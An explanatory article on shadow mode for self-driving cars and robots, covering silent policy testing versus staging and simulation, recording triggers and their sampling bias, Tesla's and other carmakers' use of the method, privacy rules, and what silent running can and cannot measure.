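# Shadow mode in robotics: testing a driving or robot policy without letting it act

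## What is shadow mode, and why do robots need a substitute for a staging environment?

Shadow mode is a way to test the software that drives a car or controls a robot. The software runs on the machine and receives live sensor readings, while a person or an older, trusted system keeps control. At each moment the software computes what it would do, and the machine logs that action without sending it to the brakes or motors. Engineers later compare the log with what the human did and what happened on the road.

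Developers of self-driving cars are the best-known users of shadow mode, though air traffic control used it earlier and web developers use a similar method. Software companies usually test a new version of a program in a private copy of their system before releasing it to customers. Developers of self-driving cars use shadow mode instead because they can't make a private copy of a public road and the people on it.

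### The basic terms in one drive

A woman is driving down a narrow city street at 30 km/h. A delivery van is stopped half on the pavement ahead, and another car is coming the other way. Her car has cameras, radar and a computer running a learned driving program in shadow mode. She brakes and waits behind the van. At the same moment, the program computes a path that would take her car around the van before the oncoming car arrives.

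The driving program is a *policy*, a learned program that turns sensor readings into actions or planned paths. Some policies output steering angles and brake pressures, while others output a line of points for the car to follow over the next few seconds. *Actuation* means sending commands to the brakes, steering, motors or gripper so that the machine moves. In shadow mode, the policy does all of its computing without actuation, and its planned path around the van is saved to a file.

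A test is *open loop* when the policy's outputs do not affect its later inputs. The woman has stopped, so the next camera image shows the back of a van regardless of what the policy computed. In a *closed loop* test, the policy's actions do affect its later inputs, as in real operation. If the policy had been in control, the next image would have shown the oncoming car from the middle of the road, and every later decision would have started from that position.

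*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) sets out the closed loop as a cycle. At each time step the simulated environment takes in the driving system's action, together with anything the test itself prescribes (another car speeding up, for example), and returns a new state of the world and a new set of sensor readings. Write *s* for the state of the street, *a* for the policy's action, *h* for the human's action and *F* for whatever the street does next. Then:

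- closed loop: *s*(t+1) = *F*(*s*(t), *a*(t))
- shadow mode: *s*(t+1) = *F*(*s*(t), *h*(t))

In shadow mode the policy still computes *a*(t), but *a*(t) appears nowhere on the right-hand side.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the car had taken the policy's action instead of the human's. The oncoming driver might have slowed down and waved the car through, or the two cars might have met beside the van. The log contains the policy's full plan but not the other driver's reaction to it, because the car never carried out the plan.

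### What a staging environment gives a software team

A *staging environment* is a copy of the production system (the one that real customers use) in which new software can act and fail without affecting them. For example, before an online shop replaces its payment program, the team can test the new one on separate servers, with a database of invented customers and a dummy bank. If the program charges every card twice, nobody loses money. The team restores the database from a saved snapshot, fixes the fault and repeats exactly the same purchase.

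In a staging environment, the new program can act. It writes to the database and later reads data that reflects what it wrote, so staging is a closed loop. The weakness is that the simulated customers do only what the testers thought of.

Mirrored traffic, which software engineers also call shadow deployment, gets around this. A router sends a copy of each incoming request to both the current version of the program and the new one. The customer receives the current version's reply, while the new version's reply is only logged. Engineers must also block the new version's side effects so that a payment program, for example, doesn't actually charge the card. They then compare the two replies to each request. tianpan.co's *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing*, a practitioner's essay from June 2026, credits the method with catching crashes on a kind of query that earlier tests missed, as well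 as malformed outputs and unexpected rate limits.

Shadow mode in a car works much the same way, with sensor readings in place of requests and a human driver in place of the current version.

### Why nobody can copy a street or a kitchen

A team can make an exact copy of a payment system because it consists of data and programs. A street also includes weather and people. Builders could reproduce a junction somewhere else, but not the behavior of everyone who uses it, such as a cyclist rushing to work. A kitchen is smaller, and a laboratory can fit one out with ordinary cupboards, but the next kitchen a household robot works in may have a drawer that sticks, a wet glass on the edge of the sink and a toddler.

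Failures can do damage in both ordinary software and driving, but engineers can restore a database from a snapshot, and they can't undo an injury to a pedestrian. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (Li, Bai et al., 2023) contrasts the real environment, where iteration is slow and trial and error is costly, with virtual closed-loop environments, where software can fail quickly and often.

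Developers do have partial copies of the real road, such as test tracks. On a track, the car, the tyres and the braking distances are real, and the car's actions affect what happens next. But hired drivers and dummies stand in for the public, and they do what the test plan prescribes. *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017), an empirical study of testing practice in the car industry, found that manufacturers relied on proving grounds for work such as release tests of active safety systems, but tried to keep testing there to a minimum because it was expensive. They also drove on public roads, but at that time they did so mainly to collect data for simulations and did not treat the drives themselves as tests.

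A simulator costs less per run and resets at once, but it reproduces only the consequences that somebody modelled. In *EDGAR*, Karle, Betz and colleagues (2023) measured how far a real vehicle's motion can differ from that of its *digital twin*, a detailed virtual duplicate. The vehicle, also called EDGAR, is a converted Volkswagen van used for research at the Technical University of Munich. The team drove the van in a curve for 20 seconds, holding the steering wheel at 90 degrees while the speed rose. They then gave the twin the same control inputs and let it predict the motion without corrections. The twin matched the van's orientation well, but its speed and position drifted, with a typical speed error of 1.15 metres per second, or a little under 6%.

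The sensors showed a gap too. The van's cameras and laser scanners can take their readings up to 25 milliseconds apart, and at 30 km/h the van travels about 20 centimetres in that time. When the team projected the laser points onto the camera image, the misfit on a pole at the edge of the picture was 2.9% of the image width with the van standing still, 5.2% at 30 km/h and 6.8% at 50 km/h. The van also carries microphones, partly for detecting sirens, and no open-source driving simulator modelled microphones when the team wrote. These errors come from a handful of recordings of one vehicle, and better models could shrink them. Engineers know how to measure such physical effects, but an oncoming driver's patience is harder to model.

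A single test can also combine track and simulation. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) divides a test set-up into functions, each of which can be real, emulated or simulated. The driver, for instance, can be a person, a robot that turns the steering wheel, or simulation code. What a test leaves out therefore depends on which parts the engineers replaced, and readers can't fully work that out from the label "track test" or "simulation".

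### Realism against consequences

Staging keeps the consequences of actions and gives up realism. Shadow mode keeps realism and gives up consequences.

In a simulator, the policy does swing out around the van, but the simulated oncoming car brakes or fails to brake according to its programming. In shadow mode, the van, the glare on the windscreen and the oncoming driver are all real, but the swing never takes place. Neither method shows how the real driver would respond to the swing, because that requires giving the policy control. Li and colleagues describe systems trained only on collected data as observing human driving from a bystander's perspective. Their point is about learning, but it also applies to testing in shadow mode, where the policy observes traffic without affecting it.

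Web software has the same limit when a task takes several turns. If each request stands alone, as with a postcode lookup, the mirrored reply contains nearly everything worth checking. This is not true of a chat assistant. In an example from an essay on tianpan.co, the new version's first answer is slightly less specific than the current version's, but a rubric that scores one answer at a time rates them as equal. A user who received the vaguer answer would have asked a follow-up question or given up. Users saw only the current version's answer, however, so the new version never receives a reply to its own. The essay opens with a team that promotes a model because its answers matched the current model's in the shadow run. Within a day, user metrics collapse on a class of queries that the run had rated as matched.

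The story includes no data and seems to be a composite. But the mechanism it describes needs little data to support it, because the logs of a mirrored run cannot contain conversations that the new version influenced.

Driving is an extreme case of a task with many steps. A policy that replans ten times a second makes 1,800 plans in a three-minute drive, and each plan, if the car carried it out, would change the sensor readings used to make the next one.

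### What people confuse with shadow mode

The word "shadow" causes some of the confusion. DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, uses "shadow driving" for a practice he wants developers to abandon, in which a person in the driver's seat hands control to the system under test and stands ready to step in. That person is usually called a *safety driver*. The policy acts and the human watches, which is the reverse of shadow mode. The loop is therefore closed, and a mistake can hurt someone.

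EDGAR's controls keep the two apart physically. In the mode that Karle and colleagues call measurement driving, the van's electronics separate every actuator interface from the self-driving computers, while the added sensors and the computers stay on. In autonomous mode the software steers, accelerates and brakes within set limits on public roads, and a safety driver can override it by hand. (The van also has a mode that leaves the added hardware without power, and one for closed test areas that lifts the software's limits on acceleration and allows speeds up to 130 km/h.)

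Measurement driving serves two purposes, recording data and running the software silently, and both use the same wiring. A car that is only recording data saves images and the human's steering. In shadow mode, the car also runs a policy and can record the policy's output at each moment.

Engineers can also get those answers afterwards by feeding saved recordings to a policy on a server. This is also open loop, and it lets them try many versions of a policy on the same stretch of road overnight. But the server can only use data that somebody chose to save, and it has no deadline. In shadow mode, the policy runs on the car's own computer, must finish each plan in time, and encounters any dirt or sensor faults that occur during the drive.

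| Method | Where the policy runs | Who controls the machine | Consequences of the policy's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging or closed-loop simulation | In a copy | The policy | Yes, inside the copy |
| Shadow mode | Live, on the machine | A human or an older system | None |
| Safety-driver testing | Live, on the machine | The policy, with a human ready to take over | Yes, on the road |
| Data recording | Nowhere | Usually a human | None |
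| Re-running saved logs | Later, on a server | Nobody, as the drive is over | None |

### Other names, and an older use in air traffic control

The car industry commonly calls this method "shadow mode", a name that Tesla's use helped spread. Karle and colleagues call it ghost mode, and Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, a doctoral thesis from Darmstadt, calls it silent testing. In Wang's setup, a human or an earlier automated system drives the real car. The system under test receives the real sensor inputs but steers a virtual vehicle and has no connection to the real actuators. Wang argues that this tests a driving function under real conditions without additional risk.

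Air traffic control used the term "shadow mode" well before self-driving cars made it familiar. In the 1990s, the developers of the Center-TRACON Automation System, American software that helps controllers sequence arriving aircraft, tested their tools in simulations and in shadow mode on live traffic. They delayed operational trials of one tool until they had resolved the design problems these tests exposed. *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, a plan for trials of a system for running an airport tower from a distance, uses "shadow passive mode" to mean that the new system does not interfere and has no active part in managing traffic.

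A more recent British project uses the term "shadow mode" more loosely. NATS, the company that runs most of the country's air traffic control, planned "shadow mode live trials" for 2026 with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. According to Aerospace America, an AI agent would receive the same real-time information as the human controllers at the Swanwick centre and send instructions to digital aircraft inside a digital twin of the airspace. The project would then compare the agent's performance with the controllers'. The trial is a hybrid of shadow mode and staging, because the agent receives real inputs but its instructions affect only simulated aircraft. Once the agent turns a digital aircraft that the human controller left on course, the simulated traffic no longer matches the real traffic, and the comparison then depends on how accurately the twin models flight.

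## How is a policy run silently, and what gets recorded?

To run a policy silently, engineers give it the same sensor readings as the program driving the car but don't connect it to the controls. The car's cameras produce far more data than it can upload, so engineers save only a few seconds of each drive, and which seconds they choose largely determines what they can learn.

### From the camera to the reviewer

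In the street with the delivery van, the woman's car already runs software that can act, such as emergency braking. The silent policy, or *candidate*, needs the same camera images. The car can write each image to memory that both programs read, along with the time the camera took it. If the candidate reads an image a tenth of a second late at 30 km/h, the car has already moved 83 centimetres. A plan that looks careless in the log may have been sensible for the outdated image, and reviewers need accurate time stamps to tell the difference.

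The candidate computes its path on the computing capacity that the live software leaves free. Su Qingtao, who interviewed Chinese engineers and executives for the car-industry outlet 42HOW, writes that shadow mode should use little computing power and not slow the driving system down. This makes a fair test difficult. If the live software has strict priority, the candidate may finish its plans later than it would if it were in control, or skip some of them, but without that priority it could delay the emergency brake.

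When Su wrote, most Chinese production cars with basic driver assistance used Mobileye's EyeQ4 chip, and Mobileye did not let carmakers run shadow software on it. Carmakers would have had to add a second chip, which Su expected them to do in only a few vehicles. Newer chips have more capacity. The American electric carmaker Rivian presented its driving computer at an event in December 2025, and the chip can run up to four models at once, according to machine-made notes of the event on Coconote.

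The car must also keep the candidate's commands from reaching the brakes and steering. The Munich research van EDGAR does this in hardware. Hardware separation is harder in a customer's car if the computer running the candidate also handles emergency braking. Software then has to send the live program's commands to the brakes and the candidate's to a file, and one wrong setting could let a candidate's command through. Engineers can test for this on a bench by making the candidate output a full-braking command and checking that no message reaches the brakes. They also have to mute the candidate's warnings, because a chime that makes the driver look up changes the drive they want to observe.

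Cutting off the commands also makes the log harder to interpret. Many driving systems have a planner, which chooses a path, and a controller, which turns the path into steering and pedal commands. In shadow mode the controller's output has no effect on the car, because the human is driving. Su reports that companies infer the planner's decision from this output, so they can mistake a fault in the controller for a bad decision by the planner.

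Meanwhile, the car keeps the last few seconds of the drive in a *ring buffer*, a fixed block of memory in which each new image overwrites the oldest. By the time the woman brakes, the van has been in view for several seconds, so a recording that started when she braked would miss the van's approach. The buffer can't hold much more than those few seconds. Tesla's cars have eight 5-megapixel cameras, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk by the head of the company's AI team (Elluswamy, 2026). At 36 images a second, the rate at which Tesla's simulator generates the same eight views, the cameras would produce 1.44 billion pixels a second. With one byte per pixel, 30 seconds would fill 43 gigabytes before compression.

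A *trigger* is an onboard rule that determines which moments the machine saves and uploads. In the van example, the rule might fire whenever the candidate's planned speed exceeds the car's real speed by more than 10 km/h for one second. The woman has stopped and the candidate plans to pass the van at 20 km/h, so the trigger fires. The car copies the buffer to permanent storage, records for a few more seconds, and adds the candidate's plan and the driver's pedal movements. Rivian's recorder tags and compresses each clip before uploading it, according to the notes on Coconote. Compression can remove fine detail, so engineers who re-run the candidate on the saved clip may get a slightly different plan from the original.

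Finally, engineers have to interpret the clip. Su describes how they trace an unexpected emergency brake back through the software. If the perception module detected an obstacle that wasn't there, the fault lies in perception. If perception was correct but the prediction module wrongly predicted that a neighbouring car would cut in, the fault lies in prediction. This analysis takes skilled people a lot of time, and many clips turn out to be useless. A perception error often makes the planner look wrong, so the car uploads a "bad decision" that was a reasonable response to bad input.

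### What no trigger catches

Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running in its cars by 2021, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR ‘21*, a summary of a conference talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work. Many did not depend on the driver's actions. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), which covers the same talk, mentions triggers for disagreement between two cameras, or between a camera and the radar. Others detected scenes that engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and cars carrying objects on the roof. Su describes another that fired when the box the software draws around a detected object shook too much from image to image.

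Clips chosen this way are a biased sample of driving. Let *E* mean that the candidate makes an error at a given moment, and *T* that a trigger fires. The candidate's overall error rate is then:

P(*E*) = P(*E* | *T*) · P(*T*) + P(*E* | not *T*) · P(not *T*)

Reviewers can use the clips to estimate P(*E* | *T*), the error rate when a trigger fires, and the cars can count how often triggers fire. But the clips contain no information about P(*E* | not *T*), the error rate in the moments the cars didn't save.

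Suppose a fleet passes through a million moments, triggers fire in 1,000 of them, and reviewers find errors in 300 of those clips. If the candidate also errs in one in every thousand of the remaining moments, it makes another 999 errors that the engineers don't know about, more than three times as many as the reviewers found. The 30% error rate in the clips can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary driving either, because the triggers were written to find trouble.

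Saving some moments at random would fix this in principle. In the same example, 10,000 random clips from the untriggered moments would contain about ten errors, enough to roughly estimate the error rate in those moments. But the cars would have to upload ten times as many random clips as triggered ones, and nearly all the random clips would contain no errors.

Comparing two sources is most likely to miss the errors they share. If the camera and the radar both miss a pedestrian, they agree, so the trigger doesn't fire. An old and a new network trained on the same labels may also make the same mistake. Removing a sensor also removes a comparison. By the time of Karpathy's talk, Tesla had begun shipping cars without radar, so those cars could not check the camera against it.

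Later processing can hide other faults. In a case Su describes, the detection module loses an object, but a later step fills the gap and produces a smooth track. The planned path is normal, so comparing it with the driver's doesn't reveal the fault. Some companies instead look for sudden jumps between the two stages, a method Su calls labour-intensive.

At the 2021 talk, an audience member asked Karpathy whether software could generate the triggers automatically. TechTalks reports that he thought this would be very hard, because general-purpose triggers would not match the ways the network fails. A person has to suspect that tunnels are a problem before writing a trigger for tunnels, so the triggers mostly cover faults that engineers have already imagined. Comparisons between sensors can fire in a scene nobody expected, but they still need one of the two sources to be right.

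Engineers can add triggers after the cars are on the road. Armstrong reports in *Tesla Applies Autopilot-Style Feedback to Other Systems With Dynamic Triggers* that Tesla extended the method from driver assistance to other parts of the car. Rivian can also send new triggers to cars in use, according to the Coconote notes. New triggers shorten the wait for data after somebody discovers a blind spot, but they can't recover past events that the ring buffers have already overwritten.

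Cars discard a very large amount of data. Tesla's 2021 training set held a million ten-second videos, or about 116 days of driving, and took up 1.5 petabytes, about 1.5 gigabytes per video. Elluswamy said in 2026 that Tesla's fleet could produce roughly 500 years of driving data every day. At that rate, it would produce 116 days of data in less than a minute. He argued that collecting everything and filtering it later would waste a lot of resources, so Tesla first identifies interesting events, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road.

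### Tesla's account from 2016 to 2021

Tesla introduced the idea to the public as a way of persuading regulators. On 19 October 2016 the company announced that all its new cars would carry hardware for full self-driving, and that the software would at first run without acting. The Verge's *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016) reported that the logs would show false positives, when the software would have acted without need, and false negatives, when it would have failed to act in real danger. After a crash, Tesla would check whether the software would have avoided it, and the company would also look for cases in which the software would have caused one.

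Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in 'Shadow Mode'* described the method as logging each moment when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted and comparing it with what the driver did. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters he expected that the data would show a lower accident rate than human driving and that regulators would then be comfortable approving the system. Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, quotes him as saying, "Then we are at a point where we can allow it to take action." Teslarati also noted that Tesla had data from about 220 million miles with Autopilot hardware, while experts thought proving safety would take billions.

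Tesla made more limited use of shadow mode in 2017, when it changed the Autopilot hardware in its new cars. A spokesperson told Electrek that automatic emergency braking would be inactive in these cars and run in shadow mode while Tesla validated the hardware. Electrek's *Tesla adds ‘calibration period’ for vehicles with new ‘Autopilot 2.5 hardware’* reported that Tesla expected this to take three to six weeks and that affected owners should receive a notice in the car.

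Emergency braking suits silent running because it acts rarely, and both braking needlessly and failing to brake are dangerous. A *false activation* is an unnecessary intervention, such as hard braking on an open motorway with a lorry close behind. In shadow mode, Tesla could log where the new hardware would have braked, without exposing anyone to a false activation. But silent running adds no risk only if the car keeps its existing safety features during the test, and these owners drove for those weeks without working automatic emergency braking.

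Tesla described the practice most formally in its letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles on the 2017 reporting year, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted at length in February 2018. Tesla wrote that features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls" in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. It said it could compare these features with Autopilot and with the way people drive. Tesla also said it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year, so it had no *disengagements* to report, meaning cases in which a test car's autonomous mode is switched off or a person takes over.

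The letter refers to "billions of miles" of driving data from customers, but Tesla did not state for how many of those miles any particular feature ran silently, on what share of the cars, or how much video the cars sent back.

At an investor event in April 2019, Karpathy gave the example of a network that silently predicted when a car in the next lane would cut in. The software checked seconds later whether the car had done so. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), Musk confirmed that, whether Autopilot was on or off, the neural network was watching and learning. In the process that Karpathy later described, the learning took place outside the cars. Cars collected examples, engineers trained the network on Tesla's own computers, and the cars then received the new version.

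According to his 2021 talk, Tesla ran a network in the cars in shadow mode, observed its predictions and adjusted the triggers. Engineers turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions, added similar examples to the training data, and retrained the network. The team repeated this cycle seven times while developing a system that measured the distance and speed of objects from cameras alone. TechTalks reports that the team compared the silent network's output with the previous network, the radar and the driver's behaviour, and spent four months developing the triggers. NVIDIA, whose processors Tesla used for training, described the same cycle.

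Tesla's description of shadow mode's purpose changed between 2016 and 2021. Musk had promised a statistical comparison between software and human drivers, which would require a complete count of the software's good and bad actions. Karpathy described a search for useful training examples. A biased sample is fine for training, and even preferable, because a network learns little from another hour of empty motorway. But Tesla can't use the same sample to compare accidents between software and human drivers unless it also knows what happened in the moments left out.

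### The dispute over what ran in customers' cars

Some Tesla owners doubted that their cars did what Musk had described. In *Seeing the world in autopilot, part deux*, a 2018 thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum, one poster wrote that shadow mode as Musk described it "does not exist and never existed", and that the same was true of fleet learning. Another disagreed, citing a forum member called BigD0g, who believed that Tesla was tracking cases in which the driver did one thing and the car "wanted to do something else". The second poster considered this tracking to be shadow mode.

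Neither of them produced code or logs in the exchange, so it is weak evidence for either side. Part of the disagreement was also about words. A car that saves a clip when the driver runs over something the software took for an obstacle is comparing the software with the driver, but only at selected moments, and it may keep no record of the thousands of moments when they agreed. Someone could call Musk's account true because of this trigger, or false if they understood him to mean a continuous comparison between human and computer.

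Better evidence came from an owner known as verygreen, who extracted data from his car's Autopilot system. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* reported in 2017 that he had found a network able to recognise construction zones, a function Tesla did not then offer drivers. Several owners also noticed that their cars were uploading more data. These findings support the claim that Tesla ran unreleased recognition software in customers' cars, but they don't show that the cars planned a full drive in the background and compared it with what the driver did.

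Su found similar doubts in China, where many carmakers had adopted the term. After about a year of conversations with managers and chief technology officers, Su concluded that the industry had "mythologized" shadow mode. Carmakers usually described it as comparing the system's decisions with the driver's. Zhang Hongbin, a company co-founder, told Su that this comparison was only a small part of shadow mode, and that checking perception and prediction separately yields a wider range of training data. Cui Dixiao, chief scientist at another company, said engineers also use shadow mode to check whether a new function works properly or has side effects.

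According to the interviews, few companies could turn recorded road scenes into simulations, which Su considered the main way to get value from the clips. Some carmakers that had advertised shadow mode later said that their data had "not been activated". Treating the driver as the correct answer, which Su objected to, is a separate problem because drivers make mistakes and differ from one another.

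The strongest evidence is for the narrow claim that Tesla ran features silently in customers' cars. The company told a regulator this in writing, and in 2017 it told buyers that one named feature was running this way. Karpathy publicly described the engineering in enough detail for others to copy it. All of this comes from Tesla, though the owner's discoveries are consistent with it. None of these documents contains the tally Musk described in 2016, of crashes the silent software would have prevented and crashes it would have caused.

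### What carmakers said in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 Tesla published *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety data supporting its case for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its current driver-assistance system. The eight studies listed in the overview cover cars that the system drove under a person's supervision, rather than cars in which it ran silently. They include collision rates in customers' cars and fixed test routes in six European cities. Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose when to switch the system on, and that its fleet-wide figures don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Silent running would avoid the selection effect of drivers' choices, since the software could run wherever people drive, but it would produce no collisions to count.

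In the same year, Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest of Tesla's engineering challenges, because the policy's actions change what happens next. He presented a neural network for evaluation that generates the next camera images from the policy's actions, and customers' cars supplied examples of rare events.

A feature that Tesla began shipping in September 2026 makes it harder to separate silent software from active software. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) explains that the car can switch on its self-driving software while a person is driving, for example when a frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not prevent it. The software can then steer, brake or accelerate on a highway below 85 mph, provided it detects no pedestrians, cyclists or slippery surface. Some software must therefore assess the danger while the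 human drives, though Teslarati does not report whether the full driving policy runs continuously in the background. Either way, the software needs a way to take control of the car, and engineers have to test the conditions under which it does so.

Rivian runs new versions of its software in the background in what it calls "Apprentice mode", according to notes from its December 2025 event. Chief executive RJ Scaringe said in the presentation that the company's cars follow a data policy that picks out "important and interesting events" (Fortune, 2025). Rivian trains a large model on these events away from the car, then distils it, training a smaller model to reproduce its behaviour on the vehicle's computer. According to the event transcript on Coconote, this collection began with the second generation of Rivian's R1 vehicles, launched in mid-2024 with five radars and 55 megapixels of cameras.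 Rivian writes that the cars tag events before sending them to its servers, where software organises and labels them automatically.

BMW and Mercedes-Benz have recently started collecting video from customers' cars too, but they describe only recording. BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data* covers selected exterior-camera recordings, which are triggered by events and combined with other sensor data. BMWBLOG reports that the company's Neue Klasse models can save up to 120 seconds of video around events such as hard braking. Mercedes-Benz, which had collected video only from test vehicles, announced that from the end of July 2025 it would store short sequences from customers' cars at certain locations or during predefined events (Automotive World, *More safety on the roads*). A hard-braking trigger needs only a reading from the car's motion sensors or brakes, so a carmaker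 can collect such clips without running a candidate policy. These announcements are therefore not evidence of shadow mode.

### Consent, location and mapping rules

BMW began collecting image data in Germany on 1 April 2026 from customers who had agreed, and planned to extend the programme gradually across the European Union, according to All About Industries' *BMW Collects Image Data from Customer Vehicles*. Mercedes-Benz also requires owners' explicit agreement. Consent protects owners, but it further limits the sample. If people in some regions or age groups agree less often, the clips will underrepresent the roads they use, and changing the triggers won't correct that.

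The people filmed by the car have not agreed to be recorded. BMWBLOG reports that BMW removes identifying information from the footage. If that includes blurring faces, a reviewer may no longer be able to tell whether a pedestrian had noticed the car. BMW's recordings also include the vehicle's location, which engineers need to match a clip to a junction but can also reveal where the owner lives.

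China also restricts recording under its mapping law. In 2022 its Ministry of Natural Resources classed the collection of coordinates, images and laser scans by connected cars as surveying, which requires a licence. A carmaker without a licence has to work through a licensed Chinese company, even to collect a ten-second video clip.

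## What can silent running measure well?

Engineers can sometimes tell whether the policy was right by watching the rest of the clip. If the policy labelled a shape at the kerb as a litter bin, and two seconds later the clip shows a person walking from that spot into the road, the label was wrong regardless of who was driving. But later images can't show whether the policy was right to plan a path around the delivery van, because the car never took that path.

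Engineers can score an output passively when its correctness does not depend on the policy having acted. Write *y*(*h*) for the correct answer given what the human did, and *y*(*a*) for what the correct answer would have been if the car had carried out the policy's action instead. The log contains only *y*(*h*). Comparing the policy's output with the log is therefore a fair test when

*y*(*a*) = *y*(*h*)

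or when the two differ too little to matter. They are equal for anything already fixed when the policy produces its output, such as whether the shape is a person. They are nearly equal for many events in the next few seconds that the car barely influences. For most manoeuvres they can be very different.

Silent running therefore suits some parts of a driving system better than the whole. The web page *Verification and validation* describes the Darmstadt silent-testing method as testing "partial functions or capabilities" in the background, though the Darmstadt group has also tried it on complete driving systems.

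### Perception and hindsight

A perception module estimates which objects are around the car and where they are. A cyclist waiting 80 metres ahead may be a smudge in the camera image. Four seconds later, a car travelling at 50 km/h is about 24 metres away, and the cyclist appears more than three times as tall. Anyone labelling the first image can look at the later one before deciding what the smudge was. This produces a *hindsight label*, which is made with data that arrived after the moment being labelled.

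Hindsight also helps with automatic labelling, because a program on a server can run slowly and use the whole clip, while the program in the car must run in real time. Tesla's 2021 training set contained six billion labelled objects, according to Dynamically Typed. One person labelling an object every second, nonstop, would need 190 years to label them all. Karpathy stressed automatic labelling in his talk.

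Painted lane markings are convenient for testing a detector because they don't move. Suppose the detector estimates where the left-hand line runs 40 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the car gets there in about three seconds, and its cameras then record the same line from close up. Engineers can convert the early estimate and the close-up one to the same coordinates and measure the difference.

In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024) extended the Darmstadt method to perception and tested it on a lane-marking detector. They used an existing dataset to generate adversarial images, which are designed to make a detector fail. Their metrics identified the detector's corner cases, the unusual inputs it could not handle. This is evidence that the metrics can find failures that researchers have provoked. Ordinary driving is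 a harder test because nobody knows beforehand which images will cause trouble, and worn paint on a wet road may cause a different kind of failure than an adversarial image does.

The same group also set up pedestrian crossings of varying danger and ran several virtual vehicles in parallel, each from a different starting state. They found that this covered more situations and exposed unsafe ones they had not known about, particularly those prone to false positives, where the software detects objects that aren't there.

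Even without labels, engineers can also look for contradictions in a detector's output. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues did this in two ways in *Failing to Learn* (2017). The first method used a tracking program to follow each detected car from image to image. If the detector found a car in several images and then lost it while the tracker still had it, the method marked a possible miss. The second method compared the detector's output on the left and right images of a stereo camera, which should contain nearly the same objects.

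Many of these contradictions come from the tracker, so the team trained a classifier to separate real misses from tracking errors, using features such as the suspected object's size, position and overlap with other detections. The classifier was trained only on computer-game images, but it also worked on KITTI, a set of real road recordings. The team measured average precision, which reaches 1 when every real miss ranks above every false alarm. With the best of three detectors, flagging every contradiction between successive images as a miss scored 0.87, and the classifier raised this to 0.94. With a weaker detector, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.87.

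Ramanagopal and colleagues point out that even miles driven by humans can validate a detector this way. But if the detector misses an object in every image, as it might with a pedestrian in an unusual costume, there is no contradiction, so the method can't find the object.

The team looked only for missed objects, partly because test drivers can easily notice when the car stops or swerves for an object that isn't there. In shadow mode the car doesn't react to these false detections, so engineers lose that signal. They can sometimes identify the errors in hindsight, for example when the human drives straight through the place where the software detected a concrete block.

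A perception score also has to account for timing. In an example from *Failing to Learn*, a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector finds it ten images late. At the ten images a second in the team's recordings, that delay is one second, and a collision may already have happened by then. If engineers count only whether the detector eventually found the car, they'll record a success.

### Predictions that come true or don't

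The silent cut-in network that Karpathy described in 2019 made predictions that the car could check a few seconds later. Suppose a fleet runs a similar network for a week and counts a prediction as correct if the neighbouring car moves into the lane within three seconds. The network predicts 1,000 cut-ins, of which 850 happen. The fleet also records every cut-in, predicted or not, and counts 1,200. The network's precision, the share of its predictions that came true, is 85%. Its recall, the share of actual cut-ins that it predicted, is 71%.

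Engineers can measure recall for cut-in predictions because the cars can observe a cut-in whether or not the network predicted it. The cars can report four running totals instead of uploading video: correct predictions, false predictions, missed cut-ins, and moments when the network correctly predicted no cut-in. If the network outputs probabilities, engineers can also check its calibration. For example, a cut-in should have followed about one in five of the moments to which the network gave a 20% chance.

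These scores still depend a little on the human driver. Other cars cut in more often ahead of a driver who leaves a 30-metre gap than they would ahead of a policy that kept a 15-metre gap. The scores therefore measure how well the network predicts the traffic around human drivers, which may differ from the traffic around the policy.

TU Darmstadt's *Verification and Validation Methods for Automated Vehicles of Level 4 and 5* describes using failed predictions to decide which data to save. The institute looks for "surprises" in a system's behaviour, for example by reviewing its models' past predictions. A failed prediction is useful even when the human and the policy would have done the same thing, because it shows an error in how the software interpreted the scene.

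A prediction can be much better than chance and still have little practical use. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when drivers hand control to driver-assistance software and when they take it back, includes a comparison with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Openpilot's driving model continually estimates the probability of its own disengagement. *BATON* recovered these estimates from the logs of 26 routes, five of them in the test set, and checked them against what happened. Openpilot was driving before each takeover, so this was not shadow mode, but the scoring works the same way.

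The estimates from openpilot scored 0.29 on a scale where uninformed guessing would score about 0.12 and perfect prediction 1. A simple model trained for the task scored 0.77 on the same moments, though five test routes are too few for a firm ranking. In the wider benchmark, the best model caught only 28% of takeovers when allowed one false alarm per hour of driving. Engineers who score a silent predictor therefore need to set the rate of false alarms that drivers would tolerate, then measure what share of takeovers it catches at that rate.

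### Latency, crashes and impossible commands

Silent running can detect some faults without comparing the program's decisions with what happens on the road. A program that makes 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each, and the car's computer can time every one. It can also detect software crashes, memory leaks and sensor messages that arrive in the wrong order.

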